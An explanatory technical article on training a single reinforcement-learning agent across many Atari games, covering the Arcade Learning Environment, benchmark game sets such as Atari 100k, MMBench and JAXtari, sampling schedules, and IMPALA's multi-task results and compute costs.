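# Training one agent on many Atari games at once: how the benchmarks are built and what they test

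## Atari games as tasks, and one agent for all of them

Multi-task Atari training is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. One neural network, with one set of weights, practises many games for the Atari 2600 home console and must then play all of them. Most Atari research instead trains a new network for each game and lists the results side by side. The two approaches can look the same in a table of scores, so it matters what the games give a learning program and what "one agent" means.

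### Screens, actions and rewards

The Atari 2600 came out in 1977, and over 500 games appeared for it. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a research platform of the same name (ALE), which runs these games on an emulator and presents each one as a task for an agent, the program that plays and learns. Bellemare and colleagues valued the games because they were varied and individually interesting, and because people outside the research had made them, so no researcher could shape a task to suit a method. ALE is still in active use, and version 0.12.0 came out in May 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*.

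An agent playing an Atari game receives screen images, or frames, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high in up to 128 colours. The console produces 60 frames per second. The agent chooses from 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. The reward is the change in the game's score since the last frame. An episode starts when the game resets and normally lasts until the game is over.

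A single frame leaves out information such as which way the ball is moving in *Breakout*. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave their network the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. They also used frame skipping, in which the emulator repeats each action the agent chooses for several frames, usually four. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent can play several times as many frames for little extra computation. A step is one decision, so with a skip of four, each step spans four frames and there are 15 steps per second of play. The common training allowance of 200 million frames is then 50 million steps, or about 38 days of continuous play.

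The list of actions in ALE matters more for a multi-task agent than for one trained on a single game. Many games ignore some joystick movements, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, most tasks by default offer only the actions that have an effect. Action number 3 can therefore differ from game to game. A network with one set of outputs for all games needs a common list, and Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, gave theirs all 18 actions in every game.

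The other setting is randomness. The original games are deterministic, so the same button presses always lead to the same result, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence without using the screen at all. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, built such an agent, the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found so far with occasional random changes. In *Space Invaders* it averaged 1,432 points after 50 million frames, against 673 for DQN, the deep learning method of Mnih and colleagues. Their remedy was sticky actions. At each frame there is a probability ς that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one:

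$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the agent's choice and $A_t$ is the action that the emulator carries out. With ς = 0.25, now the default, the Brute's score fell to 148 points and DQN's stayed level at 687. The disturbance is mild, because at a frame skip of four, the chance that a new action has no effect for the whole step is 0.25⁴, or one in 256.

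Older studies often guarded against memorising differently, by starting each test game from a varied position. But the game is still deterministic after the start, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. Multi-task results that rely only on varied starts are therefore weaker evidence that an agent has learned to respond to the screen.

### How agents learn from reward

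Reinforcement learning describes all this with a few terms. The **state** is the situation in which the agent must choose; in practice, for Atari, the recent frames stand in for it. The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing: it assigns each action a probability in each state. The **return** is the sum of all future rewards from a given moment, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

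The **discount** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, under seven seconds of play, counts for about 37% of its full value. At 0.9999 it counts for 99%. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game whose only reward is one point for finishing, where a discount below 1 makes a fast finish better than a slow one. Agents train on discounted returns, but researchers judge them on the undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally play better when trained with a discount.

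The **value** of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. The value of an action in a state is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy.

Value-based agents learn action values and derive their play from them. DQN has a network $Q(s, a; \theta)$ with weights θ, which takes the frames and outputs one estimate per action. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps discovering things. After each step it has a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, and from these it forms a target:

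$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Suppose the network's estimate of an action's value is 5, the reward is 1, and the best action in the new state is valued at 6. With γ = 0.99 the target is 6.94, so the estimate is 1.94 too low, and the update adjusts the weights to reduce that error. To keep training stable, the agent computes the target with an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, which changes only at intervals. It also stores its experience and learns from random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order.

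Actor-critic agents learn the policy directly. One output of the network, the actor, gives the action probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates the value $v(S_t)$ of the current state. After some play the learner compares the return with the critic's estimate and changes the policy's weights η in proportion to

$$(G_t - v(S_t))\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

If the return was higher than the critic predicted, the action becomes more likely, and if it was lower, the action becomes less likely. The critic's prediction also moves towards the return. In both families, the size of an update grows with the size of the errors, and so with the size of the returns. This is a nuisance when training on one game, but it becomes serious when a game with rewards in the thousands and a game with rewards of single points update the same weights.

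### General algorithms and general agents

DQN was a general algorithm, in that it used the same network design and settings on every game, but it did not produce a general agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) state the goal as a single algorithm, with fixed settings, that learns each game separately. In their experiments, each game took about a week on one graphics processor and produced a network of roughly 1.5 million weights. The 49 games of the standard comparison therefore yield 49 networks, each trained on a single game.

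DQN used the same design for every game but learned new weights each time, and the wording in the literature is often unclear about this. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 of creating "a single neural network agent" for as many games as possible, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DQN as training "a single convolutional neural network" to play 49 games.

The most prominent case is Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. The last game it passed was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Agent57 has to retrain for every new game, which coverage tended to miss. Separate training also made it easier to use different settings for different games. A discount of 0.9999 let a simpler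 agent beat the human score on *Skiing*, but made learning very unstable across the full set. Agent57 has a controller that picks the discount and the amount of exploration during training, and because each game had its own run, the controller could settle on different values in each. A single agent trained on all the games would not automatically have that freedom.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) write in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that when a separate agent is trained on each game, "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". A multi-task agent is an attempt at a general solution. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on the full set of 57 Atari games. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time and send their experience to a central learner, which updates one set of weights. This design suits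 multi-task training because different actors can play different games. The actors always play with slightly outdated weights, so the learner applies a correction called V-trace, which reweights their experience to fit the current policy.

### Many games as one decision problem

Hessel and colleagues give the formal version. Each game *i* is a decision problem $D_i = (\mathcal{S}_i, \mathcal{A}_i, p_i, \gamma)$, with its own states, its actions, its rules $p_i$ for what follows each action, and a discount. The *N* games merge into one larger problem whose states are pairs:

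$$\mathcal{S} = \{(s, i) : s \in \mathcal{S}_i,\ i = 1, \dots, N\}$$

A state is now a screen together with the game it belongs to, and one policy has to cover all the pairs.

No action in *Pong* ever leads to a state in *Breakout*, so the merged problem consists of *N* disconnected games, and the best policy for the whole is simply the best policy for each game. The merged problem does not reward an agent for carrying anything from one game to another. The games affect each other only through the network, because they share its weights and its finite capacity and training time. Hessel and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to tasks competing for the limited resources of one learning system. A high score on the merged problem could therefore come from a network that reuses what it learns across games or from one that learns each game separately within the same weights.

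The number *i* is the task index, and agents differ in who gets to know it.

- **Hidden from the network.** Sharma and colleagues used the architecture of a single-game agent, with no input or output that identifies the game. In their simplest version, a random draw picks the next game after every episode, and the network has only frames and rewards to go on. (Their better versions keep a record of scores for each game, but only to decide what to train on next.)
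- **Used only in training.** The critic of Hessel and colleagues has *N* outputs, one per game, and experience from *Pong* updates only the *Pong* output. The policy never receives the index. Since the critic plays no part in choosing actions, the finished agent runs without being told which game is on.
- **Given to the policy.** The index can be an extra input, or it can select a separate set of action outputs for each game. Hessel and colleagues describe access to the index at test time as the usual arrangement in multi-task learning, and as the easier one.

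For ordinary Atari games, hiding the game index from the agent probably withholds little information, since *Pong* and *Ms. Pacman* look nothing alike and a few frames should be enough to tell them apart. The larger effect is on the weights, because without the index the agent can't use separate outputs, which give each game a part of the network that training on the other games doesn't change. The index is more informative for game variants, the alternative modes and difficulty levels built into many cartridges, because two variants can have nearly the same screen but different rules.

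### Other work under the same name

"Multi-task" also covers three lines of research that do not train on all the games together. In continual learning, the agent trains on the games one after another. Progressive networks, a well-known example, add a new column of weights for each game, so the network grows with every game. Sharma and colleagues note that the published results stopped at four tasks and that someone has to choose the order of the games.

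Distillation starts with a single-task expert for every game, then trains one student network to imitate them. The student can play many games with one set of weights, but it learns from the experts' behaviour instead of the score, and training the experts takes most of the resources. Machado and colleagues noted in 2017 that transfer work in ALE was still restricted to a dozen or so similar games and generally relied on an expert, instead of having one agent learn all the games concurrently.

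The remaining line of work trains a network on one game and has it learn additional tasks from the same stream of play. One example is Agent57, whose network learns 32 policies at once, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. Badia and colleagues describe the exploratory policies as auxiliary tasks that help train the shared network. Agent57 is therefore a multi-task learner in this sense, even though each network plays only one game.

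### Scores on a human scale

Raw scores do not compare across games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In van Hasselt and colleagues' tables, random play scores 1.7 points in *Breakout*, the human player 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. In *Ms. Pacman*, DQN scores far more points, 2,311, but its normalised score is only 13% because the human player scores 15,693 and random play 307.

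The scale is uneven across games. In *Double Dunk*, the human is only 3.1 points above random play, so an improvement of about 12 points raised the score from 17% to 397%. In *Skiing*, a perfect run scores only about 108%, by the figures of Badia and colleagues. A few games with a small gap between human and random scores can therefore dominate the mean across games, which is why the median is the more common summary.

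The human score used for comparison also varies. Bellemare and colleagues recorded a beginner, who averaged 156 points in *Seaquest*, while the reference human in the later tables scored 20,182. DQN's 5,286 points in that game are 34 times the beginner's average but 26% on the later scale.

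## Which games go into the benchmark

A multi-task agent's average score depends heavily on which games it includes. Sharma and colleagues trained one kind of agent, with the same settings and network size, on three different sets of six games. In each game they divided the agent's score by a single-task expert's published score and capped the result at 1. The agent averaged 0.80, 0.60 and 0.65 on the three sets, and the same kind of agent averaged 0.92 on a set of eight games. More games should make the problem harder, so here the choice of games mattered more than their number.

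### Hand-picked sets

Sharma and colleagues used seven sets, which they numbered MT1 to MT7.

| Set | Size | Games |
|---|---|---|
| MT1 | 6 | Space Invaders, Seaquest, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Name This Game, Star Gunner |
| MT2 | 6 | Asterix, Alien, Assault, Time Pilot, Gopher, Chopper Command |
| MT3 | 6 | Breakout, Centipede, Frostbite, Q-bert, Kung Fu Master, Wizard of Wor |
| MT4 | 8 | Atlantis, Breakout, Bowling, Crazy Climber, Seaquest, Space Invaders, Pong, Enduro |
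| MT5 | 12 | all of MT1, plus Asterix, Alien, Assault, Bank Heist, Gopher, Tutankham |
| MT6 | 12 | Atlantis, Amidar, Breakout, Bowling, Beam Rider, Chopper Command, Centipede, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Pong, Road Runner, Phoenix |
| MT7 | 21 | all of MT5, plus Amidar, Chopper Command, Breakout, Beam Rider, Bowling, Centipede, Krull, Kangaroo, Phoenix |

"Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling" explains the size of each set but not most of the individual picks. It takes MT4 from Actor-Mimic, an earlier distillation method, so that its scores can be compared with an existing result. MT7 is the hard case, with 21 games that look very different from one another. The paper leaves out a ten-game set from another distillation study because that study's results came from a network four times the size of a single-game one. The paper's own network is the size of a single-game network for up to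 12 games and twice that size for 21.

Sharma and colleagues tuned all their settings on MT1. MT5 and MT7 contain every game in MT1, so good scores on those two partly reflect performance on the tuning games. MT2, MT3 and MT6 share no game with MT1 and are cleaner tests. None of the seven sets includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Private Eye* or *Venture*, in which an untrained agent can play for a very long time without seeing a reward. High scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence that an agent explores well.

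### All 57 games, and the 26 of Atari 100k

A benchmark can avoid hand-picking by using every game, which in practice means 57. These are the 49 games of the DQN comparison plus *Berzerk*, *Defender*, *Phoenix*, *Pitfall*, *Skiing*, *Solaris*, *Surround* and *Yars' Revenge*. They are still a selection, since ALE covers more than 100 games, as Farebrother and Castro (2024) note in *CALE*. Their own experiments use 60 games, adding *Air Raid*, *Carnival*, *Elevator Action*, *Journey Escape* and *Pooyan* and omitting *Defender* and *Surround*. Two papers that both report results on "all" the Atari games may therefore be averaging over different sets.

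Atari 100k is a smaller set for agents that have to learn quickly. It allows 100,000 steps per game, which is 400,000 frames or just under two hours of play. Kaiser and colleagues introduced it in 2020, keeping only games in which their own method or an existing one did better than random play within that allowance. The 26 games are *Alien*, *Amidar*, *Assault*, *Asterix*, *Bank Heist*, *Battle Zone*, *Boxing*, *Breakout*, *Chopper Command*, *Crazy Climber*, *Demon Attack*, *Freeway*, *Frostbite*, *Gopher*, *Hero*, *James Bond*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull*, *Kung Fu Master*, *Ms. Pacman*, *Pong*, *Private Eye*, *Q-bert*, *Road Runner*, *Seaquest* and *Up'n Down*. This selection rule favours games that give rewards early, and *Private Eye* is the only one of the four rare-reward games above in the set.

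Kaiser and colleagues built the 26-game set for single-task agents, but multi-task researchers have adopted it. *Mixture-of-World Models* uses it to test an agent that groups games and gives each group its own part of the network. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) work out the design of their agent, ScaleZero, on eight games and then test it on the 26. The eight range from games an agent masters quickly, such as *Pong*, to games that need much more exploration, such as *Seaquest*. They also include *Hero* and *Chopper Command*. These four games are all among the 26, so the larger test partly repeats the smaller one.

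A small set of games can also hide differences between designs. When Pu and colleagues replaced the network's image-processing part with a quite different type, scores on the eight games hardly changed. They put this down to the limited visual variety of the set, so the choice could still matter on the full set of 57 games.

### The Atari part of MMBench

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduced MMBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks for a single agent. Most of the tasks involve controlling simulated robots and other bodies, and 27 are Atari games. Seventeen of those games are also in Atari 100k. The other ten are *Atlantis*, *Beam Rider*, *Double Dunk*, *Ice Hockey*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix*, *Robotank*, *Space Invaders*, *Tutankham* and *Yars' Revenge*. The paper also gives *Bowling* as an example of a training game, but it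 does not appear in the game-by-game results. MMBench does not include *Breakout* or any of the four rare-reward games.

In the other MMBench tasks, the agent receives the state as a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The Atari games have no such list, so MMBench gives the agent the console's 128 bytes of memory, which ALE offers as an alternative to the screen, according to the Farama Foundation. Images of 224 by 224 pixels are optional, and most of the published experiments don't use them.

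Hansen and colleagues call the memory bytes "admittedly not ideal", because they limit what an agent can transfer between games. Each game uses the memory differently, so the byte that holds the ball's position in *Pong* may hold something unrelated in another game. MMBench also contains a second, newly written Pong in its MiniArcade group. The two would look much alike on screen, but the lists of numbers the agent receives from them probably have almost nothing in common.

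The actions come from CALE, the interface that Farebrother and Castro built for agents whose outputs are continuous quantities instead of choices from a list. The agent gives three numbers: how far to push the joystick, *r*, between 0 and 1; the angle of the push, θ; and a value for the fire button. The console still recognises only nine joystick positions, so CALE has to convert the push into one of them. It works out the horizontal and vertical parts,

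$$x = r\cos\theta, \qquad y = r\sin\theta$$

and counts each part only if it is larger than a threshold τ. Take Farebrother and Castro's example of *r* = 0.61 and θ = 2.53, which gives x ≈ −0.50 and y ≈ 0.35. With τ = 0.3 the console registers up-left, and with τ = 0.4 it registers left. With τ = 0.5, the value they settled on, x falls just short and the joystick counts as centred. Above about 0.71 the diagonals become impossible to reach.

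CALE gives every game the same three outputs, which is convenient for a multi-task agent but rules out a shortened action list. In *Breakout*, the standard ALE interface offers four actions, while a CALE agent can trigger all 18 joystick events, most of which are useless in that game.

Atari episodes in MMBench last 1,000 steps. Hansen and colleagues chose a fixed length because a strong agent can keep a game like *Assault* going for more than 100,000 steps. At the usual four frames per step, 1,000 steps is 67 seconds of play. They rescale each game's score to a 0 to 1 range that accounts for the short episodes, so MMBench scores cannot be compared with human-normalised scores.

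Atari games make up 13.5% of MMBench's tasks, so the overall average depends little on Atari scores. Hansen and colleagues' agent averages 0.44 over all 200 tasks and 0.13 on the Atari games. They suspect the Atari score is low partly because many of the games have little in common beyond the action space. Other groups have since used the benchmark. For example, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same 200 tasks.

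### Variants of one game

A set can also consist of many versions of one game, which ensures that the tasks have something in common. Machado and colleagues gave ALE agents access to the cartridges' own modes and difficulty levels. *Space Invaders*, for example, has versions in which the shields move or the invaders are invisible. The researcher picks the version when starting the game. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the shortened action list may depend on the version, so an agent that trains on several versions still needs a common list of actions.

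The original programmers set these variants decades ago. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games from scratch as code that researchers can edit and run on graphics processors. They can make the paddle in *Breakout* 40 pixels wide or 4, let the ball drift to the right, or add gravity. They can also remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo* or start *Alien* with one egg left. Some games, such as *Asterix* and *Centipede*, had no modifications at release. JAXtari leaves out the cartridge modes and difficulties, so its variants are separate from those.

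JAXtari's rewritten games are close to the ALE originals but not identical. Agents trained on the two versions have similar learning curves and final scores of the same order of magnitude, but Delfosse and colleagues do not present JAXtari as a drop-in replacement for ALE. Averaging scores across the two would be a mistake.

JAXtari's main test set is unusual in that its makers chose the games by type:

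- **Shooters and space games:** *Asteroids*, *Beam Rider*, *Gravitar*, *Phoenix*, *Seaquest*
- **Platform and action games:** *Freeway*, *Frostbite*, *Kangaroo*
- **Mazes:** *Ms. Pacman*
- **Paddle and ball:** *Breakout*, *Pong*
- **Sports and racing:** *Enduro*, *Skiing*, *Tennis*
- **Sparse reward:** *Montezuma's Revenge*

Not every variant is a sensible addition to a training set. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best way to play. One version of *Beam Rider* penalizes shooting, though the screen may look the same. An agent that trains on both this version and the ordinary game, and sees only the frames, cannot tell which behaviour will be rewarded, so it will do badly in at least one of them however well it learns. Adding a task index makes the pair a fair test, because the agent can use the same knowledge of the game in both versions and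 change only whether it shoots.

### Holding games out

Researchers sometimes hold games out of training or tuning for different purposes. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their first agents on five games (*Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*) and tested them on 50 others drawn at random. The agents still learned each test game from scratch, so the split guarded against settings that suited only a few games but did not test whether practice on one game helps with another.

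Testing an agent on a new game requires weights trained on other games. MMBench has 20 further tasks, from several of its groups, on which a trained agent gets a limited amount of extra practice. MMBench2, the follow-up dataset in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), keeps 10 of its 210 tasks out of training. JAXtari holds out variants of games, so the agent trains on the ordinary version and then plays the modified one with no further learning. Agents often score lower on the modified version even when the change makes the game simpler.

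### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether joint training helps, and compares two sets of six tasks. The first set has only paddle-and-ball games. Atari has few of these, and the JAXtari category contains only *Pong* and *Breakout*, so the researcher adds four *Breakout* variants: wide paddle, narrow paddle, drifting ball and gravity. The second set is six games drawn at random from the 57.

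The network can share much of what it learns across the games in the first set, because each one requires it to find a small moving ball, work out from the last few frames where it is heading, and move the paddle there in time. But it has to connect this ball tracking to different actions, since the paddle moves sideways in *Breakout* and up and down in *Pong*. Players originally used a special paddle controller for both games, which ALE replaced with joystick actions, so pushing right moves the *Pong* paddle up.

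The random set will look quite different. It has about a 1 in 100 chance of containing both *Pong* and *Breakout*, and a 37% chance of containing at least one of *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*. Based on Farebrother and Castro's list, about half of its games will use all 18 actions, while *Breakout* uses four and *Pong* uses six.

Now suppose the multi-task agent beats the single-task experts on the paddle set and loses to them on the random set. It would be natural to conclude that agents share what they learn when games are related. There are other explanations:

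- **Extra practice.** Five of the six paddle tasks are nearly the same game. If each task gets as many frames as its expert had, the multi-task agent has had about five times as much practice at *Breakout* as any one expert. That is real sharing, but between versions of one game.
- **Easy games.** An agent that matches the expert in one game and reaches 0.3 of the expert's score in the other five averages 0.42. Replace one of those five with a second easy game and the average rises to 0.53, though the agent has not become any better at anything. The paddle set, with its frequent rewards, may simply be the easier one.
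- **Games nobody learns.** If the random set includes *Pitfall*, both the expert and the multi-task agent may score nothing there, and the game then carries no information about sharing.

The number of actions may also matter, but the evidence for this is weak. When Farebrother and Castro compared a continuous-action agent with DQN, the games where the continuous-action agent did worse were not systematically those with few actions.

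A better design would compare the agent on each game with an expert trained on the same number of frames, and match the two sets on how well the experts do. It would also use several random sets. Sharma and colleagues' three six-game sets gave averages from 0.60 to 0.80 with the same method, so a gap of 0.1 between one paddle set and one random set could easily be due to which games were drawn. Even then, a poor result on a random set would not show that the agent can't share what it learns between games, since those games may have little worth sharing.

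### Predicting 57 games from five

Training on all 57 games takes a lot of compute. To reduce it, *Atari-5* (2022), by Aitchison and colleagues, identifies the five games whose scores best predict an algorithm's median score on the full set. These are *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q-bert*. The prediction is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the five normalised scores, with weights fitted to the results of published algorithms, and it is usually within about 10% of the true median. Five games can predict the median this well because scores in many Atari games are correlated across algorithms.

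The weights describe only that pattern. Aitchison and colleagues also predict the score in each game from the scores in a set of ten. In the equation for *Asterix*, *Battle Zone* has a weight of −1.08, so a higher *Battle Zone* score lowers the predicted *Asterix* score if the other nine scores stay the same. This doesn't mean that skill at *Battle Zone* harms play in *Asterix*.

When each game has its own network, the score in *Phoenix* doesn't depend on whether another network is learning *Pong*. In a multi-task agent, the two games compete for the same network parameters, so an improvement in one may lower the score in the other. Scores that rose together across single-task algorithms may therefore move in opposite directions in a multi-task agent, and the fitted weights would then give the wrong median.

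How much this matters depends on how a researcher uses the five games. Training on all 57 and reporting only the five saves very little compute, because nearly all of it goes into training and the finished network needs little to play the other 52. Training on the five alone takes 1 billion frames instead of 11.4 billion, at 200 million frames per game, but it is a different problem because the network divides its capacity among far fewer games.

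Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that the set of games makes a large difference to which method looks best. They compared three rules for deciding which game to train on next. One came first on both 12-game sets, scoring 0.67 and 0.76, but last by a wide margin on the 21-game set, scoring 0.38.

Refitting the Atari-5 weights to multi-task agents would require scores from many agents, each trained jointly on all 57 games, but the subset is supposed to make those runs unnecessary.

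## Uniform sampling and fixed frame budgets

Researchers usually start with a uniform sampling schedule, which treats every game alike when dividing up the agent's practice. They can do this in at least four ways, by giving each game the same number of episodes, frames or actors, or the same share of each training batch. The choice can change a game's share of the practice by a factor of five or more.

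### Four kinds of uniform

Equal episodes is the simplest rule to program, and the baseline agent of Sharma and colleagues follows it by drawing the next game at random after every episode. Suppose there are two games, one with episodes of 2,000 steps and one with episodes of 20,000. One episode of each takes 22,000 steps, and the first game gets only 2,000 of them, or 9%. In general, if episodes of game *i* last $L_i$ steps on average, its share of the practice is

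$$\text{share}_i = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Giving each game equal frames means switching games after a set number of steps instead of at the end of an episode. If one game's episodes are ten times as long as another's, the agent then plays ten episodes of the short game for every one of the long game. Drawing a game at random after each episode could produce the same split, but the short game would need a 10-in-11 chance of being drawn.

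Sharma and colleagues allow 50 million steps for each game in a set, so two games would share 100 million. The two rules divide that total as follows.

| Rule | Short game: steps | Short game: episodes | Long game: steps | Long game: episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal episodes | 9.1 million | 4,545 | 90.9 million | 4,545 |
| Equal frames | 50 million | 25,000 | 50 million | 2,500 |

Splitting frames equally gives the agent fewer episodes of the long game, though it looks fairer. If that game gives its only reward at the end of an episode, the agent sees at most 2,500 rewards instead of 4,545.

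Giving each game the same number of episodes has a worse problem, because episode lengths change as the agent learns. In many Atari games a better player survives longer, so practice shifts towards the games the agent already plays well. If the agent learns to last 20,000 steps in the short game, that game's share of practice rises from 9% to 50% with no change to the schedule. If a strong agent's episodes last 100,000 steps in *Assault* and 2,000 steps in each of 20 other games, *Assault* would take up 71% of the practice.

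Researchers' choices also affect the length of an episode. Hessel and colleagues follow the common convention of ending a training episode when the agent loses a life, which makes episodes much shorter in games with several lives. In robotics the limits are arbitrary. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), a study of large multi-task networks, cuts off episodes in the Meta-World set of robot-arm tasks after 200 steps, while *Mixture-of-World Models* lets them run for 500. The dataset in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* has 260 episodes of each of its 200 training tasks. It builds on MMBench, where episodes last 500 steps in the DeepMind Control group of simulated bodies and 1,000 in Atari. If the dataset keeps those lengths, it has twice as many steps of each Atari game as of each DeepMind Control task.

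When many copies of the agent play at once, the natural rule is to give each game the same number of these copies, called actors. This gives each game equal frames only if every game runs at the same speed. Espeholt and colleagues measured speeds on two tasks from DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D first-person environments. With 48 actors, they got 21,000 frames per second on one task and 24,000 on the other, so splitting actors evenly between the two would give the faster task 53% of the frames. The gap is probably smaller for Atari, because its games take very little computation to run.

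A game's share of each training batch can differ from its share of play. Many agents, including DQN, train on samples from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses one buffer for all tasks and samples from it uniformly, so a task's share of the training equals its share of the stored steps. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, each game has its own buffer, and every update draws on all of them. Suppose 9% of the stored steps come from the short game and 91% from the long one. A shared buffer gives the short game 9% of each batch, while separate buffers can give it half. With that equal split, the agent reuses each step of the short game about ten times as often as a step of the long one.

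Even then, some games may influence the network more than others because they produce larger errors. *Mixture-of-World Models* therefore also puts an adjustable weight on each game's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Without these weights, the games with the largest losses dominated and training became unstable.

### One agent on 57 games

The IMPALA experiment of Espeholt and colleagues is the standard example of uniform training on the full set of 57. They used equal actors, and the procedure runs as follows. (The rollout length and batch size come from Hessel and colleagues, who reused the settings.)

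1. Each game has a fixed number of actors, which play only that game.
2. An actor copies the latest weights from the learner.
3. It plays 20 steps, called a rollout, and records the screens, its actions, the rewards and the probability it gave to each action.
4. It puts the rollout into a queue that all the actors share, and returns to step 2.
5. The learner takes 32 rollouts at a time from the queue and uses them to update one network.

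The network sees the last four frames, chooses from all 18 actions and never receives a task index.

V-trace, IMPALA's correction for the actors' outdated weights, compares the probability π that the current policy gives an action with the probability μ that the actor's policy gave it:

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state and $\bar\rho$ is a cap, which worked best at 1. If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.25, the step gets a weight of 0.5. If the current policy is more likely than the actor to choose the action, the cap keeps the weight at 1. The correction makes a large difference on some tasks. In one DeepMind Lab laser tag game, agents averaged 31.3 points with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction.

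A batch of 32 rollouts cannot include all 57 games. If the rollouts arrive in random order, a typical batch covers about 25 games, and any one game is missing from 57% of batches. Training is therefore uniform only over many updates. The full run has about 4.5 million updates, since it uses 11.4 billion frames at 2,560 per batch.

The 11.4 billion frames come to 200 million per game, the same number each single-task expert trained on. That is 38.6 days of play per game and six years in all.

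The multi-task IMPALA agent reached a median human-normalised score of 59.7% when Espeholt and colleagues tested it over 200 episodes per game, each starting with a random number of idle steps. The result depends on how the episodes start. Hessel and colleagues report a median of only 28.5% for IMPALA when episodes begin from positions in human play.

The experts in the same table did much better. Their means were:

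| Agent | Networks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, multi-task, deep network | 1 | 176.9% |
| A3C experts, shallow network | 57 | 285.9% |
| IMPALA experts, shallow network | 57 | 466.4% |
| A3C experts, deep network | 57 | 503.6% |
| IMPALA experts, deep network | 57 | 957.6% |

A3C is an older actor-critic method. Reactor, another single-game method, had a median of 187%, about three times the multi-task agent's. Espeholt and colleagues call their agent competitive with the shallow A3C experts, a common baseline at the time. That description is generous when judged by the mean, because the experts' mean is more than 100 points higher.

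The scores in individual games are more mixed than the averages suggest.

| Game | Multi-task agent | Deep IMPALA expert |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,609 | 300,732 |
| Breakout | 36 | 787 |
| Q-bert | 10,717 | 351,200 |
| Enduro | 971 | 0 |
| Freeway | 21 | 0 |
| Frostbite | 2,744 | 318 |
| Kangaroo | 8,241 | 1,632 |

In the last four games the multi-task agent beat an expert with the same network design and the same number of frames. Training on the other 56 games may not be the reason. Reactor scored 2,230 in *Enduro* and 31 in *Freeway* while training on one game at a time, so the IMPALA experts' zeros in those games suggest a problem with how they learned them. The multi-task agent's settings were also much better tuned than the experts'.

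### Costs outside the frame count

Espeholt and colleagues chose the multi-task agent's settings with population-based training. They trained 24 copies of the agent at once, each with its own learning rate, strength of exploration and values for two more technical settings. After the first 20 million frames, each copy was periodically compared with another picked at random. If the other was more than five percentage points better, its weights and settings replaced the copy's own. Whether or not this happened, each of the copy's settings then had a one-in-three chance of being multiplied or divided by 1.2.

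The comparison used the mean human-normalised score, with each game capped at 100%. A copy could not win by playing one game extremely well.

All 24 copies play, so the total is

$$24 \times 57 \times 200\ \text{million} \approx 274\ \text{billion frames}$$

or about 145 years of play. The learning curves show a twenty-fourth of that. Espeholt and colleagues note, under their DeepMind Lab curves, that the horizontal axis counts the data of one agent and that readers can multiply by the size of the population. Hessel and colleagues count frames the same way.

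Counting one copy makes sense because a copy that takes over another's weights drops its own, so the final network comes from a single line of training about 11.4 billion frames long. Finding a network that good took 274 billion frames, and a reader who wants to reproduce the result needs that larger number.

A smaller population may be enough. On 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, Hessel and colleagues got very similar final scores with 8 copies and with 24, although the difference was larger for a weaker version of the agent. They still used 24 copies for Atari, where using 8 would have reduced the total to 91 billion frames.

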